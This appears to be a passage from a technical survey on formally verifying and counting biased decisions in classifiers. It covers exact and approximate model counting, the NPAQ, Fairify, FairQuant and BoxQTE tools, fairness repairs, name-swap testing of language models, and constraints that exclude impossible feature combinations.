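The weighted admission rates are 74.5 percent for people from rich hometowns and 54 percent for everyone else. The gap of 20.5 percentage points equals the share of biased decisions, but only because, in this example, a rich hometown never hurts an applicant and is independent of the other features. If a protected feature helps some people and harms others, the two effects can cancel out in the admission rates, but a count of biased decisions includes both.

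The right distribution also depends on the question. The college can count how many past decisions were biased by running the classifier on each person in its records with every combination of protected values, which needs no logic. To predict next year's decisions, it needs an estimate of who will apply. A uniform count, which gives every possible instance the same weight, describes the rule itself. It is useful for comparing two classifiers that take the same inputs, or when the applicants are still unknown.

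However, a uniform count gives rare and even impossible combinations of features the same weight as common ones. If a classifier uses age, education and marital status, a teenage widow with a doctorate counts as much as a married 40-year-old who finished school. Cooper and Bousdira show that excluding impossible combinations can change whether a decision is considered fair.

A uniform count also depends on how the features are recorded. Suppose the college records grades on a ten-level scale and the classifier treats only the top level as good. In a uniform count, one instance in ten then has good grades instead of one in two, and the share of biased decisions falls from 37.5 to 27.5 percent, even though the college still makes the same decision about every applicant.

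### Why exact counting is hard

Deciding whether a formula is true of anyone is NP-complete, and counting the assignments that make it true is #P-complete. The class #P consists of the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Computer scientists believe that #P-complete problems are much harder than NP, because a program that solved them quickly could also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of classes that contains both NP and coNP.

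Counting biased decisions is no easier than counting other instances. In the earlier example Δ = r ∧ Ψ, where R is protected and Ψ is any CNF without R, a decision is biased exactly when its profile satisfies Ψ. There are therefore twice as many biased decisions as assignments that make Ψ true.

Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. Any consistent term of a DNF formula gives an instance that satisfies the formula, but different terms can cover the same instances, so adding up the number each term covers can count some instances more than once. Counting the satisfying instances of a DNF formula exactly is also intractable in general.

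### Counting on compiled circuits

Some circuits avoid double counting by construction. In a Decision-DNNF, no instance satisfies both sides of an "or", so the tester can add their probabilities. The parts of an "and" share no variables, so the tester can multiply theirs. One pass from the bottom of the circuit to the top is enough. The circuit for the admission classifier was

N₃ = g ∨ (¬g ∧ w)

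N₂ = (f ∧ N₃) ∨ (¬f ∧ r)

Δ = (e ∧ N₂) ∨ (¬e ∧ g ∧ w ∧ r)

| Part | Every literal at 0.5 | Weighted example |
|---|---|---|
| N₃ | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| N₂ | 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625 | 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 |
| Δ | 0.5 × 0.625 + 0.5⁴ = 0.375 | 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.581 |

The first column gives 0.375 × 32 = 12 admissions, as before. The second shows that the college admits 58.1 percent of applicants under the assumed probabilities. Both columns use the same circuit. Beame and Liew (2018) explain in *New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting* that the circuit does not depend on the weights, so trying another set only takes another pass. This is the main advantage of compilation for a tester who is unsure about the population.

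Quantification can destroy the structure that makes efficient counting possible. Universally quantifying a Decision-DNNF in linear time gives a circuit whose "and"s may share variables, and existential quantification gives one whose "or"s may overlap. Beame and Liew note that nobody knows an efficient way to count on circuits with overlapping "or"s in general.

The tester can avoid this problem in two ways. If a protected feature can only help, as a rich hometown does here, ∀R·Δ equals Δ|¬r and ∃R·Δ equals Δ|r. Fixing a variable keeps the circuit's structure, so the tester can run the pass once with r at 0 and once with r at 1. The results are 0.54 and 0.745, and their difference is the 20.5 percent of decisions that are biased. For other features, the tester can use an OBDD that tests the protected features last, because quantifying them out then leaves another OBDD, which is easy to count.

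None of this helps if the circuit is too large to build. Beame and Liew describe DNF formulas with only two literals per term for which every Decision-DNNF is exponentially large, and prove a similar result for SDDs.

### Approximate counting

An estimate is enough for a tester who only needs to know whether about 2 percent or about 20 percent of decisions are biased. Approximate counters with a guarantee take two settings, an error tolerance ε and a risk of failure δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies between the true count divided by 1 + ε and the true count multiplied by 1 + ε. If ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the estimate for a true count of 1,000 will be between 556 and 1,800 at least 80 percent of the time.

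Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, explain how the leading program of this kind, ApproxMC, works:

1. Pick a random set of variables and require that an even number of them be true (or an odd number, also chosen at random). About half of the solutions meet this condition.
2. Add more such conditions until so few solutions remain that a SAT solver can list them all.
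3. If n solutions remain after m conditions, estimate the total as n × 2ᵐ.

For example, if 14 conditions leave 61 solutions, the estimate is 61 × 16,384, or about one million. The program repeats the procedure with new random conditions to make a bad estimate less likely.

A tester should count the solutions of the formula for biased decisions directly, rather than subtract one estimate from another, because the guarantee is about relative error. Suppose a classifier admits 1,000 instances, 990 of them regardless of the protected features, so that 10 decisions are biased. If each estimate can be off by 10 percent, the difference between them could be 200 or even negative.

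Other estimators run faster but have weaker guarantees. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) describes several that sample solutions or simplify the problem, and notes that they offer either no guarantee or a one-sided bound that can be arbitrarily loose.

DNF formulas are an exception, because they allow polynomial-time estimates with the full guarantee. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt, 2026) gives a recent algorithm. This is useful for decision trees, because a DNF can describe a tree's inconsistent profiles. Each term combines the unprotected literals of one admitting path and one rejecting path, provided those literals don't contradict each other. A tree with 50 paths of each kind gives at most 2,500 terms, few enough to estimate the count quickly.

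### The 2019 demonstration on neural networks

Baluta and colleagues were early to apply approximate counting to bias in neural networks. Their tool, NPAQ, works on binarised networks and produces CNF formulas with helper variables. An ordinary count of such a formula's solutions can be too high, because one input may be compatible with several settings of the helpers. NPAQ therefore uses projected counting, which counts each input only once.

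They trained four networks on the Adult income data. After conversion to binary features, each input had 66 bits, which allows up to 7 × 10¹⁹ combinations. They examined three sensitive features, each with one pair of values: married and divorced, female and male, white and black. For each pair, the formula contains two copies of the network whose inputs agree on everything else. Three separate queries then count how often

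- both copies predict the same income class
- the first copy predicts high income and the second predicts low
- the first copy predicts low income and the second predicts high

The last two queries measure the direction of the bias. Four networks, three features and three queries make 36 formulas, and NPAQ finished each one within the 24-hour limit. The table gives the estimated percentage of inputs in each group. "Higher" and "lower" describe the prediction after the change.

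| Change | Neurons per hidden layer | Same | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| married to divorced | 100 | 89.22 | 0.00 | 10.78 |
| | 50, 20 | 76.59 | 4.09 | 20.07 |
| | 100, 50 | 72.50 | 4.37 | 21.93 |
| | 200, 100, 100 | 81.79 | 3.81 | 13.75 |
| female to male | 100 | 89.17 | 9.13 | 2.07 |
| | 50, 20 | 74.94 | 18.69 | 6.58 |
| | 100, 50 | 80.04 | 9.34 | 12.11 |
| | 200, 100, 100 | 83.86 | 5.84 | 10.19 |
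| white to black | 100 | 84.87 | 5.57 | 9.16 |
| | 50, 20 | 79.82 | 14.34 | 8.63 |
| | 100, 50 | 78.23 | 6.24 | 18.58 |
| | 200, 100, 100 | 82.21 | 5.84 | 10.35 |

Baluta and colleagues report that changing the sensitive feature changes the prediction for 19 percent of all possible inputs. This matches the average over the 12 rows of their table, which range from about 11 to 27.5 percent. The direction of the change varies between networks trained on the same data. Changing female to male more often raises the predicted income in two networks and more often lowers it in the other two. According to the paper's text, changing marital status to divorced moves predictions from low to high, but the table shows the opposite if its columns mean the same as they do for gender and race.

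The rows do not add up to exactly 100 because each cell is a separate estimate. The totals run from 98.4 to 103.05, which suggests that the estimates are much more accurate than the guarantee requires. With the settings used (ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2), the guarantee alone rarely establishes which of two counts is larger. Even if both estimates are within the guaranteed range, each could be off by a factor of 1.8, so the order of the true counts is certain only when one estimate is more than 3.24 times the other. Only five of the 12 rows meet this condition: the four for marital status and the one for gender in the network with a single layer of 100 neurons.

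Tighter settings took much longer. Baluta and colleagues timed them on the network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons, using the query for predictions that change from low to high. The times are in hours.

| ε | δ | Marital status | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.79 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
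| 0.1 | 0.1 | 15.74 | 5.80 | 6.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 22.48 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | over 24 | 14.68 | 15.48 |

For these queries, the extra hours gave a stronger guarantee but barely changed the estimates, which differed by about 10 percent at most.

Simple random sampling might have worked as well here, because 23 of the 24 "higher" and "lower" figures are above 2 percent. Running a network on 10,000 random inputs, each with both values of the sensitive feature, would estimate a share of 20 percent with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, and a share of 2 percent with a standard error of 0.14 points. Baluta and colleagues reject sampling because rare events need too many samples, which is a good reason when a tester is looking for one bad input in a billion. Logical counting has a clear advantage for the entry of 0.00, because a solver, unlike sampling, can prove that no such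 input exists.

The table may also understate how many decisions are biased with respect to race. NPAQ compared only two values of each feature, but the dataset has five race categories, so an input in the "same" column could still get a different prediction for one of the other three. The tests also never changed several sensitive features together.

The count also weights all possible inputs equally, although Adult's 48,842 records make up only a tiny part of the input space. Baluta and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave weighted counting to future work. Another of their experiments shows how much the assumption can matter. They trained image classifiers to give an attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contained a hidden trigger, and saved several versions of each classifier. The version that worked best on the test images also worked best on all possible images in only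 10 of 20 cases.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measures bias on Adult over a model's decisions instead of all possible inputs. It finds that 8.0 percent of decisions change with the three protected attributes, and that 0.90 percent are harmful, meaning the person would have advanced if those attributes had been different. The models differ, so the gap between 8 and 19 percent doesn't measure the effect of uniform counting. But the 0.90 percent figure comes closest to what a rejected applicant would want to know, and NPAQ has no corresponding figure.

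### Newer counters

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, replaced NPAQ's estimates with exact counts by compiling binarised networks into decision diagrams. They compared the two tools on robustness by counting how many small changes to an image alter its classification. Their tool was 5 to 1,340 times faster. They also checked NPAQ's estimates against the exact counts, and 89 of 115 fell within the promised range. That is slightly below 80 percent, but a counter that was right exactly 80 percent of the time would often do as badly by chance. Some errors were large, and in one group of tests the true average was three times the estimate.

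The speed depends on looking only at inputs close to a given image. When Zhang and colleagues compiled networks over their full input space, one with 36 inputs took three hours and one with 64 inputs exceeded the eight-hour limit. Counting all biased decisions requires covering the full space, and the Adult networks have 66 inputs.

Yang and colleagues kept approximate counting but extended the solver to handle binarised neurons directly, without translating them into clauses. Their counter also produces a certificate that a separate, formally verified program can check. A wrong count caused by a bug is hard to notice, and the certificates exposed one such bug in their solver during development. On NPAQ's 960 robustness queries, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for counting, they obtained certified answers for 827, compared with 41 for the earlier certified method. On the queries that both could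 certify, the new method was 218 times faster on average. A certificate shows that the program ran correctly, but the estimate can still be inaccurate if the random choices are unlucky.

Neither paper reran the fairness queries. Yang and colleagues' method should apply to them, since such a query needs only two copies of a network and some conditions linking the copies' inputs.

Counters for other kinds of formula have also improved. *CSB* (2026) counts solutions to formulas about fixed-length binary numbers, which suit classifiers that add up whole-number scores. It solved 640 of 661 test problems approximately and 418 exactly, while the previous leading approximate counter solved 111. None of these counters can yet handle ordinary networks with real-valued signals. For those networks, the usual approach is to divide the input space into boxes and calculate bounds on the biased share.

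## Testing classifiers too large to compile

Many trained models are too large or too irregular to convert into a formula in which a tester could quantify over the protected features. Examples include neural networks with real-valued signals and sets of several hundred deep trees. A tester can still search such a model for biased decisions, prove limits on how common they are, or build a new model that avoids them.

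### Two copies of one model

The usual method is to give a solver two copies of the model. The copies share their unprotected features, but each has its own protected features. The tester requires the first copy to output 1 and the second to output 0. For the admission classifier, the copies share E, F, G and W and have separate hometown variables, R₁ and R₂:

Δ(E, F, G, W, R₁) ∧ ¬Δ(E, F, G, W, R₂)

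One solution is (e, ¬f, g, w, r₁, ¬r₂). This is the repeat applicant, whom the classifier admits if their hometown is rich and rejects otherwise. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the classifier makes no biased decision on any possible instance. The tester doesn't need to require that R₁ and R₂ differ, because two copies of a model always give the same output for identical inputs.

The query has a solution exactly when (∃R·Δ) ∧ (∃R·¬Δ) does, so it is the earlier test without the quantification. It also works with helper variables, which made deleting literals unsafe. Each copy has its own helpers, so their values can change along with the protected features. If there are several protected features, the second copy can differ in any number of them, so the query tests them jointly.

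Ignatiev and colleagues searched boosted trees for biased pairs in 2020, and NPAQ counted the solutions to similar queries. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) encodes the two copies of a neural network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

### Fairify

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, applied the two-copy test to trained neural networks. Each hidden neuron in these networks outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A solver has to consider both cases for each neuron, so n neurons can produce 2ⁿ combinations. Biswas and Rajan found that a leading solver could not complete the test on their networks even after running for days.

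Their tool, Fairify, makes the problem smaller in three steps:

1. It cuts the input space into parts, for example by age range and working hours.
2. Within each part, it calculates bounds on every neuron's input. A neuron whose input is never positive always outputs 0, so the tool removes it.
3. It gives the solver two copies of the reduced network and asks for a biased pair in that part.

A biased pair in any part shows that the classifier is biased. To certify the classifier as unbiased, the solver has to rule out biased pairs in every part. If it runs out of time, the result is "unknown". When the reduced network is still too large, Fairify can also remove neurons that stayed at 0 in simulations, without proof that they always stay at 0. A certificate then applies only to the reduced network, which the developer could use in place of the original.

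Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks for three prediction tasks. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that Fairify found 19 of them biased, certified none and left six undecided.

Other tools replace the exact network with bounds that are quicker to compute but include outputs the network can't produce. A "no solution" answer is still a proof, but a reported pair may be a false alarm, so the tester has to run the model on it. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces false alarms by bounding the difference between matching neurons in the two copies. Where the bounds are too loose, the tool considers positive and negative differences separately. Of the 817 problems tested, it solved more than tools that split on single neurons did. The problems concerned robustness (similar inputs should get similar outputs)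 and did not test protected features.

### Certifying the input space part by part

A biased pair doesn't show how common biased decisions are. *FairQuant* estimates this by dividing the input space and trying to settle each part as a whole. Its example is a small hiring network. Applicants have an interview score s from 1 to 5, a sex m (0 for women and 1 for men) and y years of experience, from 0 to 5. That makes 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in sex. The network computes

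h₁ = max(0, 2s + 0.5m + 1.2y)

h₂ = max(0, −0.2s + 0.7m + 0.4y)

and hires the applicant if 0.2h₁ − h₂ is above 0.

FairQuant first bounds this output over all applicants. It lies between −0.2 and 2.64 for women and between −0.8 and 2.368 for men. Both ranges include positive and negative values, so they don't yet show whether any pair is biased. The tool then splits the applicants by interview score, the feature with the most influence on the output. For scores of 4 and 5, the output is at least 1.49 for women and 1.0 for men. The network hires all of these applicants, so FairQuant certifies 12 of the 30 pairs as unbiased. It certifies another six pairs with a score of 3, for a total of 60 percent.

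Running the network on all 30 pairs shows that 24 are unbiased, or 80 percent. The certified 60 percent is therefore a correct lower bound, and further splitting would raise it. In the other six pairs, the network hires the woman and rejects the man. The applicants in these pairs have a score of 1 and at most three years of experience, or a score of 2 and at least four years.

A part can also be biased throughout, if the output is always positive for one sex and always negative for the other. Any part that fits neither pattern stays undecided until the tool splits it again. After 15 splits, FairQuant also tries up to ten random inputs in each part. If one of them is biased, the tool records a counterexample, stops splitting that part and leaves all of it undecided. It stops after 20 splits even if it finds no counterexample.

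GC-3 is a network that predicts credit risk from 20 features, with age protected. Fairify divided GC-3's 435 trillion possible inputs into 201 parts in advance. It found a biased pair in 194 parts, certified six and ran out of time on one. Fairify does not report the share of inputs it certifies, so the FairQuant team calculated it as six of 201 parts, or 2.985 percent. FairQuant certified 58.44 percent of the inputs and found 25,963 counterexamples, compared with Fairify's 194. FairQuant took 6.77 seconds and Fairify took eight minutes.

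Most of the difference in the certified share comes from how the tools divide the input space. An average part in Fairify's division contains about two trillion inputs, and a single biased pair prevents the tool from certifying any of them. The counterexample totals are a poor measure of how common bias is, because each tool stops searching a part once it finds a counterexample there. For GC-3, FairQuant left 41.55 percent of the inputs undecided, so the biased share could be anywhere from almost zero to that figure.

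*FairQuant* reports results for 32 networks, including these five:

| Network (protected feature) | Hidden neurons | Certified by Fairify (%) | Certified by FairQuant (%) | Undecided by FairQuant (%) | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM-4, bank marketing (age) | 300 | 3.72 | 87.03 | 12.96 | 71 seconds |
| GC-3, credit risk (age) | 9 | 2.98 | 58.44 | 41.55 | 7 seconds |
| GC-4, credit risk (age) | 10 | 99.00 | 99.65 | 0.34 | 0.3 seconds |
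| AC-5, income (gender) | 128 | 0 | 19.12 | 80.87 | 4 minutes |
| compas-7, reoffending (race) | 10,000 | 0 | 97.59 | 0 | 101 seconds |

FairQuant found a biased pair in all 32 networks, including all 25 from Biswas and Rajan's collection. The six that Fairify had left undecided are therefore biased.

The result for compas-7 is probably less impressive than the network's size suggests, because there seem to be only 625 possible input profiles. For each of the seven Compas networks, the proven biased share equals the number of counterexamples divided by 625. If there are only 625 profiles, a tester could run the network on all of them. AC-5 is a better guide to performance with more features. FairQuant left four fifths of AC-5's inputs undecided, although AC-5 has about one eightieth as many neurons as compas-7.

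DeepGemini, an earlier tool, also splits the space and adds up the parts that contain no counterexamples. It relies on an exact solver for each part, and its published tests cover networks of up to about 250 hidden neurons.

All these shares give every possible input the same weight. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) also weights inputs by how common they are. Its method divides a small network's input space into flat-sided regions, finds the areas where the network accepts one group but not the other, and adds up their volume or estimated probability. In 11 of 16 trials, the model with the smallest biased volume also had the smallest biased share of the population. The method needs a grid over the continuous features, so 11 such features with ten intervals each would require 10¹¹ cells.

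### Boxes in tree ensembles

A tree ensemble's input space is easier to divide than a neural network's because the tests at the trees' nodes split it into regions. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) uses these regions in a tool called BoxQTE.

An input follows one path through each tree. The inputs that follow the same path in every tree form a box, defined by a range of values for each feature, and all get the same score. Zhao and colleagues' example has three trees that decide on loans using income, race and age. One box contains applicants with an income from 300 up to 600, a race code of 0 or 1 and an age below 50. The trees add 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72 to the score of everyone in it, and the model accepts them all.

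Suppose the model rejects everyone in another box, which covers incomes from 200 up to 500, race codes 2 to 4 and all ages. The two boxes overlap in income from 300 up to 500 and in age below 50. If race is protected, every accepted applicant in that overlap has a biased decision, because a different race code would move them into the rejecting box. BoxQTE uses a solver to find such pairs of boxes, so it never has to examine applicants one by one.

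The tool keeps a lower and an upper bound on the unbiased share of the input space as it runs. Suppose it has examined boxes that cover 70 percent of the space and found that 5 percent of the space is biased. At least 65 percent is then unbiased. The unexamined 30 percent could all be unbiased too, so the upper bound is 95 percent. The tool examines the largest boxes first to narrow the gap between the bounds quickly, and the result is exact when no boxes remain.

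Zhao and colleagues trained ensembles of 50 trees, each at most three questions deep, on five datasets. BoxQTE finished every test within the ten-minute limit.

| Dataset | Protected feature | Biased inputs (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | age | 0.36 | 26.4 |
| | race | 0 | under 0.1 |
| | gender | 0 | under 0.1 |
| Bank (marketing) | age | 8.17 | 101.9 |
| Compas (reoffending) | race | 2.85 | 34.0 |
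| | gender | 1.46 | 33.5 |
| Credit (credit risk) | age | 0.04 | 27.0 |
| | gender | 2.19 | 31.2 |
| LSAC (bar exam) | race | 0.09 | 226.3 |
| | gender | 0 | under 0.1 |

Some of the paper's tables say "age" instead of "race" for Compas and LSAC, but its description of the datasets lists race.

The three zeros prove that the model makes no biased decision with respect to that feature. The proofs probably took so little time because no tree tests the feature. In Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, every boosted-tree model trained on Adult was biased. A test result therefore can't be carried over to another model trained on the same data.

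For comparison, Zhao and colleagues adapted the splitting method of DeepGemini and FairQuant to trees. The best version finished nine of these ten tests, some faster than BoxQTE. It finished none of the 15 harder tests that allowed small differences in unprotected features, while BoxQTE finished them all. BoxQTE is also limited because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

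### Tolerance and confidence thresholds

BoxQTE has two optional settings that change the property it tests. One is a tolerance, which allows the two people in a pair to differ slightly in their unprotected features. A tester could then compare a woman of 40 with a man of 43. Fairify also offers this setting. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses this broader definition of individual fairness, under which no two similar people have outcomes that differ by more than a set amount.

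Tolerance makes the test stricter, because it adds pairs without removing any. But in some of the added pairs, the decisions differ for reasons unrelated to protected features. Suppose a college admits everyone with an exam mark of at least 50 and never considers sex. With a tolerance of five marks, a woman with 52 and a man with 48 count as a violation. Zhao and colleagues point out that violations are inevitable if a decision depends on a continuous feature. When a model ignores the protected feature, the test with tolerance becomes a test of robustness.

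With a confidence threshold, the test ignores bias when both decisions are close to the boundary. BoxQTE derives a confidence between 0.5 and 1 from the model's score and counts a pair of people only if the confidence for at least one of them exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the test ignores a pair in which the model accepts a man with a confidence of 0.65 and rejects an otherwise identical woman with a confidence of 0.6, even though both decisions are biased in the original sense. A classifier can therefore pass the test with a threshold and still be biased. The threshold also changes the reported percentage, because BoxQTE divides by the number of confident decisions instead of all decisions.

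Fairify can also restrict the test to a target group, such as salespeople who finished high school and work more than 50 hours a week. A certificate then covers only that group.

To test for biased decisions as defined here, a tester should set the tolerance to zero, switch off the confidence threshold and include all inputs.

### Majority prediction

The strict and lenient repairs run a biased model on each applicant with every combination of protected values. *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) does the same but returns the majority decision. Applicants who differ only in protected features get the same result, so no decision is biased, however large the model is.

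The paper's definition resolves a tie by giving a positive decision to everyone with that profile, but the printed algorithm reverses the model's decision on the applicant whenever at least half of the combinations disagree with it. If a model accepts a man and rejects an otherwise identical woman, the algorithm would reject him and accept her. Both decisions would still be biased, so an implementer should follow the definition.

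Mohammadi and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on three datasets. They also retrained each network on extra examples. For people in the training data whose decisions depended on protected features, they added the counterpart whose score differed most and gave it the same label. The last column is for a network that never receives the protected features. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Original network | Majority prediction | Retraining, then majority prediction | No protected features |
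|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 76.70 | 74.20 | 75.30 | 70.30 |
| IPUMS Adult | 81.57 | 73.23 | 79.46 | 78.90 |
| Law School | 82.72 | 74.36 | 84.14 | 74.19 |

Majority prediction alone lowered accuracy by up to 8.4 percentage points. With retraining, the largest drop was 2.1 points, on IPUMS Adult, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 1.5 percent. Accuracy on Law School rose.

The last column makes leaving out protected features look worse than it probably is. Mohammadi and colleagues trained the networks without protected features on the same share of the data they used for retraining, 1 percent for IPUMS Adult and 2 percent for Law School, while the retrained networks had already learned from the full data.

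Majority prediction can also be slow when there are many combinations of protected feature values. On IPUMS Adult, which has five protected features, prediction took about 120 seconds with the original network and 10 seconds after retraining.

### Building the property into training

Zhang and Sun try to avoid biased decisions from the start of training. They begin with a network whose weights are close to zero, so its output hardly varies. This makes the network inaccurate but easy to certify. Fairify certified one such network for each of six datasets in 2 to 38 minutes.

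Zhang and Sun randomise the protected feature during training. Each time the network processes a person's data, it receives the true value with a set probability and otherwise a different value chosen at random. They choose the probability so that, on average, the protected feature has no effect on how the weights change. This is meant to keep a network unbiased if it starts out that way.

On the test data, changing the protected feature never changed a decision by the specially trained networks. With ordinary training, the decision stayed the same for 25.6 to 96.8 percent of people, depending on the dataset and feature. The special training lowered accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points on average. The largest drop was on Compas, from 72.53 to 67.75 percent. Training on the census data took only 2 percent longer than usual.

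Zhang and Sun describe the result as a formal guarantee for all inputs, but their central theorem is only that an updated network is "expected" to be fair. The argument relies on averages over the random values and on an approximation for small updates, so an actual training run could deviate from it. They certified the networks before training but not afterwards. An institution that needs a proof would still need to run a two-copy test on the finished network.

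In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) repair a trained network instead. For a chosen set of people, they bound the inputs to the last layer across all combinations of protected values. They then look for the smallest change to that layer that guarantees each person the same decision whatever their protected values. The proof covers only the chosen people and versions of them with different protected values. Over the whole input space, the repair removed 93.16 percent of the unfairness on average, compared with 72.67 percent for the best earlier method.

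### Sampling

If a proof is infeasible, a tester can run the model on a sample of people, change their protected features, and run it again. This requires no access to the model's internals.

A sample can reveal bias but can't rule it out. If a tester checks n randomly chosen people and finds no biased decisions, the biased share could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 percent confidence level. Zhang and Sun's test set for credit risk had 200 people, so even if none of those decisions were biased, the biased share could be 1.5 percent. If one decision in a million is biased, a sample of 10,000 people will miss the bias 99 times out of 100. The 3/n limit applies only to people drawn in the same way as the sample.

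Zhao and colleagues show how much a search can miss. They ran four fairness-testing programs for an hour each on the models that BoxQTE had measured exactly. For race in the LSAC model, where 0.09 percent of inputs are biased, one program found 18,481 biased inputs, another found 75, and the other two found none. A tester who used only one of those two might have concluded that the model was unbiased.

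Those two programs did worse than random sampling should. If 0.09 percent of inputs are biased, about 3,300 random inputs, each tested with every race, have a 95 percent chance of including a biased one. Many testing programs concentrate on regions that look promising, which helps them find many cases quickly but can make them miss the biased region entirely. When such a program finds nothing, the 3/n limit doesn't apply, because its inputs are not a random sample.

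For gender in the same model, all four programs again found no bias, and BoxQTE had proved in less than a tenth of a second that there was none. The two programs that had missed the bias on race therefore gave the same result when bias was present as when it was absent.

### Swapping names in prompts to language models

Large language models are far beyond what these solvers can handle. They have billions of parameters and accept free text, so there is no fixed list of features to divide into protected and unprotected ones. Testers therefore rely on sampling. They might send a model the same CV twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and compare its recommendations.

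Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different recommendations. Suppose a tester sends 2,000 CVs under both names and the recommendation changes for 100 of them. If it also changes for 80 when the tester sends each CV twice under the same name, most of the 100 changes are probably noise. The direction of the changes is more informative. Noise should favour each sex about equally often, so a split of 75 to 25 in favour of men would be strong evidence of bias. To find out which of the 75 decisions were due to the name, the tester would still have to repeat each prompt many times or switch off the randomness.

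A name can suggest age, class, religion or nationality as well as sex or race. A difference in the model's decisions for two names may come from any of these, so the tester needs many names for each group. Stating the person's sex or race outright avoids the problem, but few real applications do so, and the model may respond differently to those that do.

The test also covers the instructions in the prompt. If 2,000 pairs show no difference with the randomness switched off, the biased share is probably below 0.15 percent for similar CVs, the same names and the same instructions. An employer who rewrites the job description or moves to a newer model in effect has a different classifier and would have to repeat the test.

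## Allowing for feature combinations that cannot occur

The test changes protected features freely, so some of the people it compares cannot exist. For example, changing only the sex of a pregnant woman gives a pregnant man. The classifier still has an output for this combination, because its formula covers every instance, but nobody will receive that decision. Testing programs often include such cases. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* tries every combination of protected values and notes that some of them may be unrealistic.

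A constraint is a condition that every possible instance meets, such as "anyone who is pregnant is a woman". Let C be the formula that joins all the constraints with "and", so C is true of exactly the possible instances. Some constraints describe the world, and others come from the encoding, for example when software stores one category as several yes-or-no features.

### False alarms

Cooper and Bousdira describe a company whose records store "male" (M) and "female" (F) as two separate features, both protected. A third feature, G, records whether an employee met their goals. A learning program produces this rule for bonuses:

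Δ = (m ∧ g) ∨ (f ∧ g)

| | m, ¬f | ¬m, f | m, f | ¬m, ¬f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | bonus | bonus | bonus | no bonus |
| ¬g | no bonus | no bonus | no bonus | no bonus |

The decisions in the top row differ, so the plain test reports that 4 of the 8 instances are biased. But the example assumes, for simplicity, that every employee is either male or female, never both, so the last two columns describe no possible employee. For the four possible instances, the rule is just g, so no decision is biased.

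A constraint can cause a false alarm even if it doesn't mention a protected feature. Another rule decides who must provide a medical certificate:

Δ = (f ∧ s) ∨ (s ∧ e)

Here F means female and is protected, S means on sick leave, and E means employed. Sex affects the decision only for people who are on sick leave and not employed. Nobody can be on sick leave without being employed, so in practice the rule requires a certificate from everyone on sick leave.

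### False clearances

The plain test can also pass a rule that it should question. In another of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, a company uses four features to decide who may work from home: whether the employee is female (F, the protected feature), works part-time (P), took parental leave before the birth (B) and took it afterwards (A). The rule is

Δ = (b ∨ a) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬a)

It allows everyone who took leave to work from home, except part-timers who took it both before and after. It doesn't mention sex, so the plain test finds no bias. However, company policy requires women who give birth to take both periods of leave, and it doesn't let part-time men take both. This is what happens to employees who took leave:

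| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time | allowed | allowed |
| Part-time | refused | allowed |

Excluding impossible instances doesn't help here. To show that the refusal depends on sex, the tester would need a part-time man who took both periods of leave, but the policy rules out that combination.

In a more abstract example, let A be a protected feature that is true if and only if exactly one of two unprotected features, B and C′, is true. Let the classifier be Δ = a.

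| B | C′ | A (forced) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | negative |
| false | true | true | positive |
| true | false | true | positive |
| true | true | false | negative |

The plain test flags every decision as biased, because it compares these four instances with four impossible ones. If the tester excludes the impossible instances, no two remaining instances differ only in A, so the classifier passes even though its decision always equals the protected value.

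It passes because a formula without A, "exactly one of B and C′", gives the same decisions. Cooper and Bousdira prove that, in general, a classifier passes the test restricted to possible instances exactly when some formula without the protected features makes the same decision as the classifier on every possible instance. The plain test would also pass the formula without A, so it gives opposite results for two formulas that make the same decision for every possible person.

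### Putting the constraints into the formulas

The tester has to require that both people in a comparison are possible. With X again standing for all the protected features, the four formulas become:

| Kind of decision | Formula |
|---|---|
| biased positive | C ∧ Δ ∧ ∃X·(C ∧ ¬Δ) |
| biased negative | C ∧ ¬Δ ∧ ∃X·(C ∧ Δ) |
| unbiased positive | C ∧ ∀X·(C → Δ) |
| unbiased negative | C ∧ ∀X·(C → ¬Δ) |

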